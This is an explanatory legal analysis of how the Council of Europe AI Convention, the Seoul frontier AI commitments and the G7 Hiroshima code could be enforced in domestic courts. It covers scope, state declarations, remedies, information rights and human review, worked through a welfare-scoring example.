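# Legal hooks for domestic enforcement in international AI instruments

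## The three instruments and what makes a commitment enforceable

International instruments on artificial intelligence are texts in which governments, or companies at governments' invitation, promise to build and use AI in certain ways. A few are treaties, but most are declarations, codes and pledges, which create no obligation under international law. Governments and companies make these promises at summits and diplomatic conferences, but people harmed by a broken promise can usually turn only to the courts and regulators of the country where they live.

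A legal hook is a feature of a commitment that lets someone inside a country bring a breach before a body with power to act on it. One example is a clause that gives people a right to sue. A law against misleading the public can also provide a hook if the commitment consists of public statements about what a company does. Many international commitments on AI have no hook, and whether a text is a treaty does not reliably show whether it has one.

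### A treaty, a set of company pledges and a code

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the Council of Europe, a committee began examining whether an AI treaty was feasible in 2019, and a successor committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The 46 members drafted it with the EU, observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and other non-members including Australia, Israel and Uruguay. Another 68 people from civil society, universities and industry took part. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention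 on Artificial Intelligence*, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024).

The Convention is addressed to states and the EU. Most of its substantive articles begin "Each Party shall", where a Party is a state or organisation for which the treaty is in force. A government can therefore breach the Convention, for instance by doing nothing about a risk the treaty obliges it to address, but a company cannot. The Convention is binding, so a Party that ignores it violates international law, though a Party may leave on a little over three months' notice.

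Companies, not states, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the UK government published its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on the first day. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported that sixteen firms agreed to them at the outset. The names in AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI and Meta, and the UK government had added more organisations by 7 February 2025. Many of them are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Among other things, they promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how a developer will assess and limit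 severe risks from those models.

All of this is voluntary, as the law firm note Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) pointed out within days. It is easy to confuse with the Seoul Declaration from the same summit, which no company signed. The Declaration, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is a statement by the leaders of ten countries and the EU about their own cooperation.

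The Hiroshima code of conduct is the oldest and loosest of these texts. It comes from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies whose meetings the EU also joins. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) is dated 30 October 2023. The code offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and it uses "should" rather than the Convention's "shall". Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it.

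The G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the code and undertook to keep it under review so that it would stay fit for purpose as the technology changed. Their digital ministers endorsed it again on 1 December 2023 as part of a wider package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, observe that the code builds on policies the G7 members already had, which may help explain why they agreed on it so quickly. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting framework, also voluntary, in which organisations publish accounts of how they follow the code.

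### From signature to entry into force

Of these instruments, only the Convention can bind a state, and it does not yet bind any. A government that signs it has not accepted its duties. Article 30 makes the treaty "subject to ratification, acceptance or approval", three names for the act by which a signatory consents to be bound. The signatory does this by depositing a document with the Council's Secretary General. In the meantime, the general law of treaties requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

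The gap between signature and ratification exists largely so that parliaments and ministries can do their part, and it can be long. In November 2025 the Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina announced that the country's human rights ministry would sign the Convention and then send the foreign ministry the papers for starting ratification (*Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session*, 2025). Bosnia and Herzegovina signed on 9 December 2025 and ratified less than eleven months later. The EU took twenty months after signing on the opening day in September 2024. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe then received the EU's ratification on 15 May, at a ministerial session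 in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force. Once this requirement is met, the Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. A signatory that ratifies later has its own three-month wait. Countries that took no part in the drafting can join only after entry into force, by invitation and with the consent of every existing Party.

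The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a public register, lists 21 signatories to the Convention and one ratification, the EU's, as of 23 October 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified five days later, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's November list showed no further signatures or ratifications of the Convention near the end of the month.

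The Convention has two of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Three of the five must come from member states of the Council of Europe, and only one has so far, because the EU is not a member. At least two of the three remaining ratifications must therefore come from member states. Fourteen other member states have signed and could ratify, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. No EU country has signed in its own name. The United States and the United Kingdom signed on the opening day, and more than two years later neither has ratified. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, but the pace so far does not make that likely.

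Nobody can breach the Convention until it enters into force, and its deadlines have not begun to run. The Council's overview page lists the EU under "Parties", but this is a loose use of the word because the EU has consented to a treaty that is not yet in force for anyone.

### Five questions about any commitment

Entry into force would make the Convention binding. It would not by itself tell a person in Oslo or Sarajevo what they could do about a breach. For that, five questions have to be put to each commitment, treaty or not:

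1. Who owes the duty?
2. Is it definite enough for someone to judge whether a breach has happened?
3. Who may complain?
4. Which body can decide?
5. What can that body order?

The instruments differ on who the defendant in a claim would be. Under the Convention it is the state, so someone harmed by a company's system would have to argue that the government failed to take the measures the Convention requires, or find a domestic law that puts a duty on the company. Under the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code, the company itself makes the promise, and its government has no obligations under them.

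Definiteness varies even within a single text. Article 24 of the Convention obliges each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, within two years of joining, so compliance is easy to check. Article 20 requires each Party to "encourage and promote adequate digital literacy", and a judge would probably find a government in breach of that only if it had done nothing at all. Other articles use qualifiers such as "seek to ensure" or "as appropriate", and under Article 13, on controlled environments for testing AI, a Party "is called upon" to act, which is barely a duty. Vague provisions still have value because a later statute can fill in the detail, but until one does, a court will have little to work with.

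Who may complain depends partly on standing, the entitlement of a person or group to bring a particular claim. Courts commonly require a claimant whom the breach has affected, which can exclude the organisation that knows most about it. A statute can allow more claimants by creating a private right of action, which lets people other than the government sue over a breach of that statute. Where a law leaves enforcement to a regulator alone, a citizen's complaint may serve only as information, which the regulator may be free to ignore.

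The body might be a court, a data-protection or consumer authority, or an ombudsman. It must have jurisdiction over this kind of complaint against this defendant, which many bodies described as having "oversight" lack. Its powers also matter, because a court that can award compensation or order a company to stop helps a claimant much more than a panel that can only publish its opinion.

A commitment can do well on some of these questions and still be unenforceable. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the year before Seoul, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI safety institute the access they had agreed to. By that account, it was clear who had made the promise and what was missing, but the arrangement was voluntary, and no regulator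 or court was responsible for making the companies comply. The responsible British ministry said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones.

### Binding is not the same as enforceable

A duty can be binding without being enforceable, and vice versa. It is binding if it has legal force, which for a treaty means force under international law. In the sense that matters for a legal hook, it is enforceable if a person or an authority can act on a breach domestically.

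Suppose the Convention is in force and a government files its first report under Article 24 three years late. The government has broken a binding and definite obligation, but it owes the report to the Conference of the Parties. Article 29, on disputes, covers only disagreements between Parties, who are to settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Convention gives a campaign group in that country no procedure for demanding the report and gives domestic courts no power to order one.

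Suppose a developer has made a voluntary pledge to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. It tells its customers that it does this, but then skips the tests. The pledge created no obligation under international law, but consumer law may still apply. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive practice, which is a statement or omission by a business that is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can do so even if the company was free never to make the promise. The offence is the misleading statement, not the missing test, so a company that openly announced it had stopped testing might not be liable.

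Binding status still matters. Article 1 obliges each Party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give the Convention effect, so a government that ratifies it must have domestic rules in place, and a hook would most naturally sit in those rules. A voluntary instrument imposes no such duty, though a legislature may still choose to copy its contents into a statute.

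Countries also differ in the effect a ratified treaty has in their courts once it is in force. In some, the constitution makes the treaty part of domestic law, and a judge can apply it if its terms are precise enough. In others, such as the United Kingdom, a treaty gives people no rights in court until parliament passes a statute to implement it.

Bosnia and Herzegovina is the only state to have ratified the AI Convention so far. As Ćerimagić explains in *RESILIO-ACCESS Country Report*, the country's constitution makes the European Convention on Human Rights directly applicable and gives it priority over all other law. That guarantee covers a different treaty, so it does not settle how a Bosnian court would treat the AI Convention. Even a similar guarantee for the AI Convention would not ensure that anyone obeyed the court. Ćerimagić calls the legal system "strikingly liberal on paper and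 chronically weak in practice", and attributes the weakness less to missing rules than to powerful actors routinely refusing to follow them.

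## Which AI activities and which actors the Convention covers

A complainant relying on the Convention must first show that it covers both the AI system in question and whoever runs it. Article 3 of the text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024) limits the treaty to AI activities with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", at any stage from a system's design to its retirement. The article requires governments to apply the Convention to their own use of AI. Their duty concerning companies is much looser, and each government chooses how to meet it.

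### Public authorities and their contractors

Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party applies the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The best guide to these words is the Explanatory Report, the drafters' commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. It can help interpret the treaty, but its interpretation is not authoritative. The report counts any public-law body at any level as a public authority, including ministries, town councils and independent agencies. It also includes private persons who exercise official powers and companies working under contract to a public authority.

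This follows a general rule of international law that a state is responsible for the conduct of those it empowers or directs. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that when a public authority delegates a task to a company that uses AI for it, the authority remains ultimately responsible. Lawyers disagree about what counts as a public power, so it is less clear which private actors fall into this category. A company that decides benefit claims for a ministry clearly does, but a privately owned hospital might not.

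### What a Party owes for other companies

Article 3(1)(b) deals with all other private actors, including most of the companies that build and sell AI. It requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's object and purpose. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that a Party must adopt or keep some measure against a risk, not merely acknowledge it. The measure can be voluntary rather than a law, and elsewhere the report mentions industry agreements that support self-regulation. A government could therefore offer company pledges like those made in Seoul as part of its answer, and a complainant who invoked the binding treaty duty would then be referred back to a voluntary promise.

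Each Party must declare, when it signs or ratifies the Convention, how it will meet its duty under this clause regarding private actors. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles and the duties on remedies and risk assessment, to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It may not use the clause to cut back its existing human rights obligations.

A Party may amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected governments that chose the looser option to develop their approach as they learned to regulate the private sector, but nothing in Article 3 prevents a Party from weakening its declaration. Article 3 also sets no notice period for doing so, although leaving the treaty requires notice. Any statute already passed would stay in force until parliament repealed it, so a complainant is much safer relying on a statute than on a declaration.

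### The declarations of Norway, the EU and Ukraine

The Dutch treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed three declarations on private actors as of 23 October 2026. The other eighteen signatories had filed none. Most of them can wait until they ratify, but Bosnia and Herzegovina had to file one by the time it ratified later that month.

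In its one-sentence declaration, the broadest of the three, Norway says it "shall apply" Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. If Norway ratifies and a bank's AI system refuses someone in Oslo a loan, that person could check Norwegian law against every article in those chapters, much as if the bank were a public office. However, the declaration names no Norwegian statute, and any complaint under the Convention would still be against the state.

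The EU chose Chapters II to VI as well. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the Union will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and other relevant EU law. Someone in the EU would therefore base a claim on the AI Act, or on the EU rules on data protection, discrimination and defective products that the decision lists. If those laws provide no claim, the declaration is unlikely to provide one.

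The same decision explains why no EU country has signed in its own name. The ministers consider that the treaty overlaps so much with EU law that only the Union should join. But if the Union cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside it.

Ukraine commits to taking "other appropriate measures" but names none. A Ukrainian with a complaint against a private company could argue only that the government had taken no appropriate measures to address the risk, and the government largely decides which measures are appropriate. Ukraine also declared that the Convention will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control there.

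Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because a Party can satisfy either with many kinds of measure. That is probably right about the minimum a government must do. The options still differ for a complainant, because Norway has accepted a list of duties that a critic can go through one by one, while Ukraine has accepted a single broad duty.

### How the private-sector rule came about

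Stoyanova shows that the Convention's drafts from 2022 and early 2023 covered AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors undertook them. Those drafts also gave people specific rights, such as a right to human review. The negotiators removed the direct regulation of companies and most of those rights in the July 2023 draft.

The argument was not over. In December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three rival versions of the scope article:

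- Option A covered all activities, whoever carried them out.
- Option B covered public authorities, and for private entities it asked Parties to take "appropriate steps".
- Option C covered everyone in principle, but obliged Parties only to take steps to address private-sector risks "progressively".

The final clause looks like a descendant of Option C, without the word "progressively" and with the declaration added.

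Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, attended plenary meetings of the negotiating committee. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) recounts that a late version let states opt out of covering private entities. She could have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because full coverage would have remained the default. Instead, a drafting group open only to potential Parties introduced the present system, which she calls "à la carte", at the very end and without meaningful discussion in the plenary.

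The public record does not show who insisted on this. The negotiating committee's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that states' positions were not publicly accessible. Some campaigners evidently suspected the United States. In a January 2024 letter, they urged Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, to seek an exception for his own country rather than ask every other state to sacrifice safeguards.

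The critics mainly argued that private companies develop and run many of the systems that affect people's rights. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". Its legal affairs committee called the difference "a significant loophole" and urged every member state to choose full coverage in its declaration. In an open letter, civil society groups warned that leaving the private sector out would give companies "a blank check".

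Just before the last negotiating session, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to any text that covered only public authorities and those acting for them. The final text is not that narrow, so it partly meets this objection. The EDPS also predicted that general wording would lead countries to apply the treaty differently, and the first three declarations support that prediction.

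The drafters' defence is that the Parties have different legal systems and that people use AI in too many settings for one set of detailed rules. An official 2020 feasibility study had already set out the advantages of a loose "framework" treaty: detailed duties might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and more states would agree to general ones. Ævarsdóttir herself accepted that countries with other legal traditions needed some leeway, and she thought the duty to report on private-sector measures partly made up for the unequal coverage. So far the leeway has brought in signatures, but no ratifications, from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

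### National security, defence and research

Article 3 also exempts some activities, even when a public authority carries them out. A Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to activities related to the protection of its national security interests, provided that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not the type of body behind it, so it also applies to a contractor doing security work. Ordinary policing remains covered by the Convention unless national security is at stake. A dual-use system also remains covered to the extent that it serves other purposes.

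Ævarsdóttir replied that the line between policing and national security can be unclear, as recent cases of targeted spyware had shown. She also objected that Parties have no duty to report their use of this exemption.

The proviso became weaker during the negotiations. Three of the four versions in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft exempted security activities only "if" they complied with international law, and referred to "essential" security interests. The final text omits "essential" and uses "with the understanding that" instead of "if". A lawyer could still argue that the Convention covers unlawful surveillance, but the older wording would have made that argument easier.

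Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the Convention without any proviso. The drafters took its language from the Council of Europe's Statute, and in their commentary they add only that other international law may still apply. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to delete Article 3(4) and let Parties restrict the Convention only where security or defence made it necessary, but the negotiating states did neither.

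The Convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would presumably cover a trial of face recognition on passers-by in a station. The exemption ends once a developer makes the system available. The drafters then expect the system, including its design and development, to comply in principle with the Convention.

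### Federal states

Article 33 lets a federal state make a reservation that adapts its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The Convention allows no other reservation, and a country must make this one when it signs or ratifies. The central government remains bound by the Convention. Where the constituent states have jurisdiction over a matter and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government need only inform them of the relevant provisions, give its favourable opinion and encourage them to act.

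In the United States, for example, cities and counties run most police forces. If the country ratified with this reservation and a city's policing software harmed someone, the federal government might fulfil its whole duty under the Convention by writing to the state's authorities. No signatory had made the reservation by 23 October 2026, but the United States, Canada and Switzerland could still do so on ratification.

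### Four cases

Article 3(1)(a) applies to a city welfare office that uses a scoring system to choose which benefit claims to investigate, because the office is a public authority and the drafters mention welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. The city's lawyers might still argue that the scoring system falls outside the Convention's definition of an AI system, which is one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The drafters contrast this with simpler software that follows rules written solely by people. A model trained on past fraud cases meets the definition, but a points table that officials drew up by hand probably does not, however harsh its results.

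If the city pays a contractor to run the system, the state's duties are the same, because the contractor is acting on the city's behalf. But if the contractor also sells its scores to private landlords, those sales fall under Article 3(1)(b), and the protection a rejected tenant can expect depends on the country's declaration.

It is less clear whether the Convention covers a frontier developer's use of an unreleased model inside the company. Because the developer is a private actor, the Convention at most requires the state to address the risk, and the research exemption may remove even that duty. Article 3 does not settle whether a model that only employees can use has been "made available for use", or whether using a model to write the company's software is research and development on that model. The Convention is probably better read as covering this everyday work, since it does not look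 much like research on the model. Tests in a sealed environment are probably exempt. Option A of the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft would have been clearer, because it lifted the exemption for systems "tested or otherwise used" in ways that could interfere with rights. The final text refers only to "testing or similar activities".

Even on the wider reading, the complainant would have to connect the danger to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and would then depend on the party's declaration. Norway's declaration applies the Convention's duties on risk assessment, the EU's points to the AI Act, and Ukraine's points to nothing specific.

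An intelligence service that uses AI to sift intercepted messages is a public authority, but a Party need not apply the Convention to that work if it relates to national security. A person under surveillance would then have to rely on other law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. In the EU, that person would have even fewer grounds for a challenge, because the AI Act also excludes systems that serve only national security purposes. The Council of the European Union has also said that the Commission should not discuss such activities at the Conference of the Parties. If the intelligence service lent the same tool to detectives investigating burglaries, the Convention would apply to that use.

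## What the Convention requires on remedies and complaints

Suppose the Convention is in force in a European country and a woman there applies for housing benefit. The town's welfare office runs her application through a model trained on past fraud cases, and the model gives her a high risk score. A caseworker reads the score and her file, then refuses the benefit. The refusal letter mentions missing proof of income but not the score.

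Articles 14 and 15 are the parts of the Convention most likely to help her. They oblige her government to provide remedies, information, a way to complain and procedural safeguards when AI affects human rights. The welfare office is a public authority, so her country's choice about how to treat private companies does not affect her case. But nearly every clause in the two articles has a qualifier, and the government she is complaining about often decides what it means.

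### The duty to provide a remedy

Article 14(1) of the Council of Europe's Convention requires each Party to ensure "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations resulting from AI activities. The Explanatory Report defines a remedy as effective if it can directly put the situation right, and as accessible if it comes with enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person who needs it.

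*Analyse juridique de base dans le cadre de l'état des lieux* (2024), by Switzerland's federal justice office (Office fédéral de la justice), reviews the Convention article by article to identify where Swiss law would fall short if the country ratified it. It says that access to a remedy in practice can depend on having the necessary information and sound advice, while access in law means a reasonable prospect of success.

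The woman could ask a court or tribunal to overturn the refusal, but Article 14(1) requires her government to provide a remedy only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The drafters borrowed their terms from older human rights treaties, each of which binds only the countries that joined it. Her country belongs to the Council of Europe, so Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights already entitles her to an effective remedy when the state violates her rights under that treaty. Someone in Japan would have to rely on the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights instead.

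The remedy must also be consistent with the state's "domestic legal system". A state cannot normally use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but this treaty makes the duty depend partly on domestic law. The phrase probably lets a government choose between a court, a tribunal and some other body. It probably doesn't let a government offer no remedy at all, because Article 14(1) would then require nothing.

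The word "violations" may be her biggest obstacle. If the caseworker misread her payslip, she can bring an ordinary appeal under welfare law, but Article 14 does not help. To use Article 14, she needs to argue something like a breach of her privacy or discrimination, for instance that the model scores foreign-born applicants higher. She can hardly do that without knowing that the model exists and how it works.

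Her position would be weaker still if a private landlord had turned her down because of the same score. The Office fédéral de la justice thinks that, even if her country had made a declaration as broad as Norway's, Article 14 should apply between private parties only where fundamental rights already have some effect between them.

### Information about the system

Article 14(2) is meant to address this lack of information. The drafters explain that AI systems are often opaque, and that people affected by them may not notice or may not know enough to use their rights.

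Article 14(2)(a) covers systems that could significantly affect human rights. It requires measures to ensure that relevant information about such a system and its use is documented, given to bodies with authority to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", made available to the people affected. The qualifier applies only to the last requirement, so a government could require the welfare office to keep good records and show them to a regulator, yet argue that showing them to the woman was not appropriate.

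She can answer that with Article 14(2)(b), which requires the same information to be "sufficient for the affected persons to contest" the decision. Information she never receives cannot meet that standard. Where "relevant and appropriate", the information must also let her contest the use of the system itself. The Office fédéral de la justice gives the example of an authority that uses an AI system without an adequate legal basis. In that case she could challenge the scoring programme even if her own score was accurate.

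So she could ask the welfare office whether a model scored her, what data it used, what the score was and how the caseworker took it into account. The Convention does not list these items. The drafters say only that the information should suit the context, be clear and meaningful, and be of real use to her in the proceedings. The Swiss office interprets the duty to give reasons as covering the reasoning in the individual case, not the general workings of the system. It also warns that reasons are particularly hard to give when the system relies on machine learning.

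The town may not have the answers because, as the Office fédéral de la justice points out, the developer will usually hold the information. A government that wants to comply would therefore need a law or a procurement contract that obliges the developer to hand it over. The developer may then claim business secrecy. The Office accepts that this and the protection of other people's data may limit what is disclosed. The drafters also allow exceptions for public order, security and "other important public interests". A welfare office, for example, will probably argue that revealing how it detects fraud would help people commit it.

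### The thresholds and who sets them

The information duties cover only systems with "the potential to significantly affect human rights". Even for those systems, an affected person's right to enough information to contest a decision applies only if the system made the decision or "substantially informed" it.

The drafters confirm that both phrases are thresholds and leave their interpretation to the Parties. Each Party assesses whether a system has a significant effect in light of the circumstances and its existing human rights law. Each Party may also define "substantially informed", as long as its definition is consistent with that law. The Office fédéral de la justice concludes that the Swiss legislature would determine what counts as significant.

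The woman has a decent case on the first threshold, since the drafters include welfare benefits among their examples of risky uses. The town might reply that the model only flags files for caseworkers to read closely, but the test is the system's potential for harm, so she need not prove that it has already harmed anyone.

The phrase "substantially informed" is a greater risk for her. The caseworker can say that the refusal rested on the missing proof of income and that the score only prompted a closer look. To answer that, she would want to compare how often the office refuses applicants with high and low scores who have the same gap in their papers. The town has those figures, but it can say that she is not entitled to them until she has shown that the score mattered. A regulator with access to the records under Article 14(2)(a) would not have this problem, because that clause applies however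 much the score influenced her case.

The French text, which is equally authentic, appears to set a stricter test. It refers to decisions "fondées en grande partie" (based in large part) on the use of the system. A score can substantially inform a decision without being most of the basis for it. Under the law of treaties, an interpreter should look for the meaning that best reconciles the two versions, and a government that wanted a high threshold would begin its argument with the French text.

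Stoyanova criticises these qualifiers and asks who decides whether harm is significant, whether a system substantially informed a decision, and whether the information is sufficient. The drafters' commentary answers the first two questions, but its answers would not reassure a claimant. It does not specify who judges sufficiency. However, a "Party" is the whole state, including its parliament and courts, so the welfare office would not necessarily have the final say.

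Stoyanova's deeper objection is that the word "significantly" divides human rights harms into two tiers. Human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences as well as serious ones, although the procedure for minor ones may be simpler. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but under Article 21 nothing in the Convention limits the woman's rights under national law or other treaties. If her government decides that the scoring system falls below the threshold, she does not get the Convention's extra help, but she keeps whatever remedies she already had.

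### Complaints and who may bring them

Article 14(2)(c) requires "an effective possibility for persons concerned to lodge a complaint to competent authorities". Unlike the clauses on information, it contains neither "significantly" nor "where appropriate". The Explanatory Report, however, says that systems without a significant effect fall outside the "specific new obligations in this Article", which could be read as applying the same threshold to complaints. A complainant could reply that the threshold appears in an information clause but not in the complaint clause, and that the Explanatory Report is not authoritative.

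Depending on her country, she might complain to a data protection authority, an equality body, an ombudsman or the oversight body that Article 26 requires. The clause does not specify what the authority must do with her complaint, though "effective" should at least rule out an authority that never reads the complaints it receives. The French version again differs, this time in her favour, because it uses "recours", which can also mean a formal appeal and is the French text's word for the remedies in Article 14(1).

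A campaign group that studies welfare algorithms is not obviously a "person concerned". Paragraph 100 of the Explanatory Report says that effective redress "may include complaints by public interest organisations", but only in some situations and in accordance with the Party's domestic legal system. Groups can cite this paragraph when they ask a legislature for standing, but it does not give them any standing they lack under national law.

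Standing for groups would matter in a case like this one. The woman sees a single refusal, but a bias against foreign-born applicants would show up only across hundreds or thousands of decisions. Most of the people refused would not know that a model had scored them, so they would not complain. If national law does not let a group complain in its own name, the group has to find one of these people and support that person's case.

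### The argument that Article 14 adds nothing

A sceptic could accept everything above about remedies and still say that Article 14 changes nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Article 14(1) requires a remedy only where a Party's other international obligations already require one.
2. A Party may "adopt or maintain" measures, so it can rely on the laws it has, and the drafters tell Parties to apply their existing frameworks to AI.
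3. The drafters say that no provision of the Convention is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations.
4. So nobody can claim anything because of Article 14 that they could not have claimed without it.

The first premise is right about Article 14(1), and the Office fédéral de la justice agrees that the article does not require countries to create new legal routes. But the premise leaves out Article 14(2), whose information duties are not limited to what other treaties require. These duties exist "with the aim of supporting paragraph 1". That phrase states their purpose, and a duty to keep records can support an existing remedy even if no earlier treaty required the records. A government could still read the phrase to mean that paragraph 2 cannot go further than paragraph 1.

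The second premise is also true, but a Party can maintain only measures it already has. If its law does not give people the information that Article 14(2) describes, the Party must adopt measures that do.

The third argument wrongly treats new duties for governments as if they were new human rights. The drafters say that the Convention sets out "various legally binding obligations" to help Parties carry out their existing human rights obligations, and in discussing Article 14 they refer to "specific new obligations". These statements are consistent if the Convention creates new duties for governments without creating new human rights.

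Swiss law is a good test because it already protects people in the woman's position fairly well. The constitution guarantees a right to be heard, which implies a duty to give reasons. The freedom of information law gives conditional access to federal documents, and the data protection law requires records of data processing. The Office fédéral de la justice nevertheless concluded that these protections did not seem to be enough for Article 14(2)(a), whose duties are broader, and that new legislation appeared to be needed.

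It found another gap under Article 14(2)(b). Swiss data protection law lets people learn the logic behind a decision only if the decision was fully automated. *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), prepared a year later by the same office under its German name, Bundesamt für Justiz, for a workshop on implementing the Convention, says that the existing rights do not cover a simple score that then feeds into a decision. This is almost exactly the woman's problem. In Switzerland she could still see her file and ask for reasons under administrative law. But because a caseworker made the final decision, she would have no right under data protection law to learn the logic behind it. If the score had substantially informed the refusal, Article 14(2)(b) would require Switzerland to give her enough information to contest it.

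This evidence comes from one country, and the office did not examine the law of the cantons, which run social assistance. But the gap probably exists elsewhere too. Stoyanova quotes a similar limit in Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, which gives people a right to have their views considered when a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. Any country that copied that wording would have the same gap when a caseworker reads a score before deciding.

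The new duties bind the woman's government, so the sceptic is wrong about what governments must do, but has a stronger point about what she can claim herself. If her government does nothing, she can say that it is in breach, but that doesn't settle whether a judge could apply Article 14 directly. Her government also doesn't have to pass a statute. A ministry might instead send welfare offices a circular telling them to disclose scores, and she might have no way to enforce it.

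According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the federal communications office, the Swiss government is drafting an act to implement the Convention, with rules on transparency and data protection, among other things. It plans to consult the public in spring 2027. If parliament passes the act, a claimant in Switzerland would do better to rely on it than on Article 14.

### Procedural safeguards and notice

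Under Article 15(1), each Party "shall ensure" effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights for people affected by an AI system that "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". This is firmer than a duty to adopt or maintain measures, but the threshold is harder to meet because an affected person must point to an actual impact, not just a potential one.

The guarantees must also be "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", which the drafters explain is meant to keep existing guarantees available and effective when AI is involved. If her country lets benefit claimants see their files, she could argue that her file must include the score. If it gives them a hearing, she could argue that the hearing must deal with the score. If it gives them neither, and no other treaty requires it to, Article 15(1) probably does not require it either.

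Article 15(2) requires only that each Party "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system. The drafters expect that a chatbot on a government website would normally need a notice, but not where the use of AI is obvious or where a notice would defeat the system's purpose, as it might in police work. Stoyanova objects that these qualifiers give governments room not to tell people, and that someone who does not know an AI system was involved cannot challenge it.

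A more basic problem for the woman is that the duty protects people who are "interacting with" an AI system, and she never interacted with the scoring model. She filled in a form, which the model scored afterwards. If she had asked the town's chatbot for help with the form, Article 15(2) might have entitled her to know that the chatbot was a machine, but she would still not have learned about the score. For that she has to rely on Article 14(2), which, as Stoyanova points out, contains no clear and straightforward duty to tell people that an authority has used such a system.

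### Does the Convention require human review?

The applicant may most want another person to look at her application again. The Convention's Explanatory Report says that where an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, the guarantees in Article 15(1) "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review by a person before or after the decision.

Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, concludes that the Explanatory Report does not make human review mandatory under Article 15. The general law of treaties lets an interpreter consult a document like the report when the treaty's wording is unclear, as "effective procedural guarantees" is. But the report uses "should", which recommends human oversight without requiring it.

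The drafting history supports the same reading. A 2021 preparatory paper called for a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions as a minimum. Negotiators dropped the right to review in July 2023. The next draft still mentioned the "importance of human review/oversight" in brackets, but the final text does not. Amoroso also cites press reports that the United States opposed binding language on human involvement. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly both asked for the treaty to include human review, but the negotiating states left it out. It would therefore be hard to persuade a court that Article 15 requires human review.

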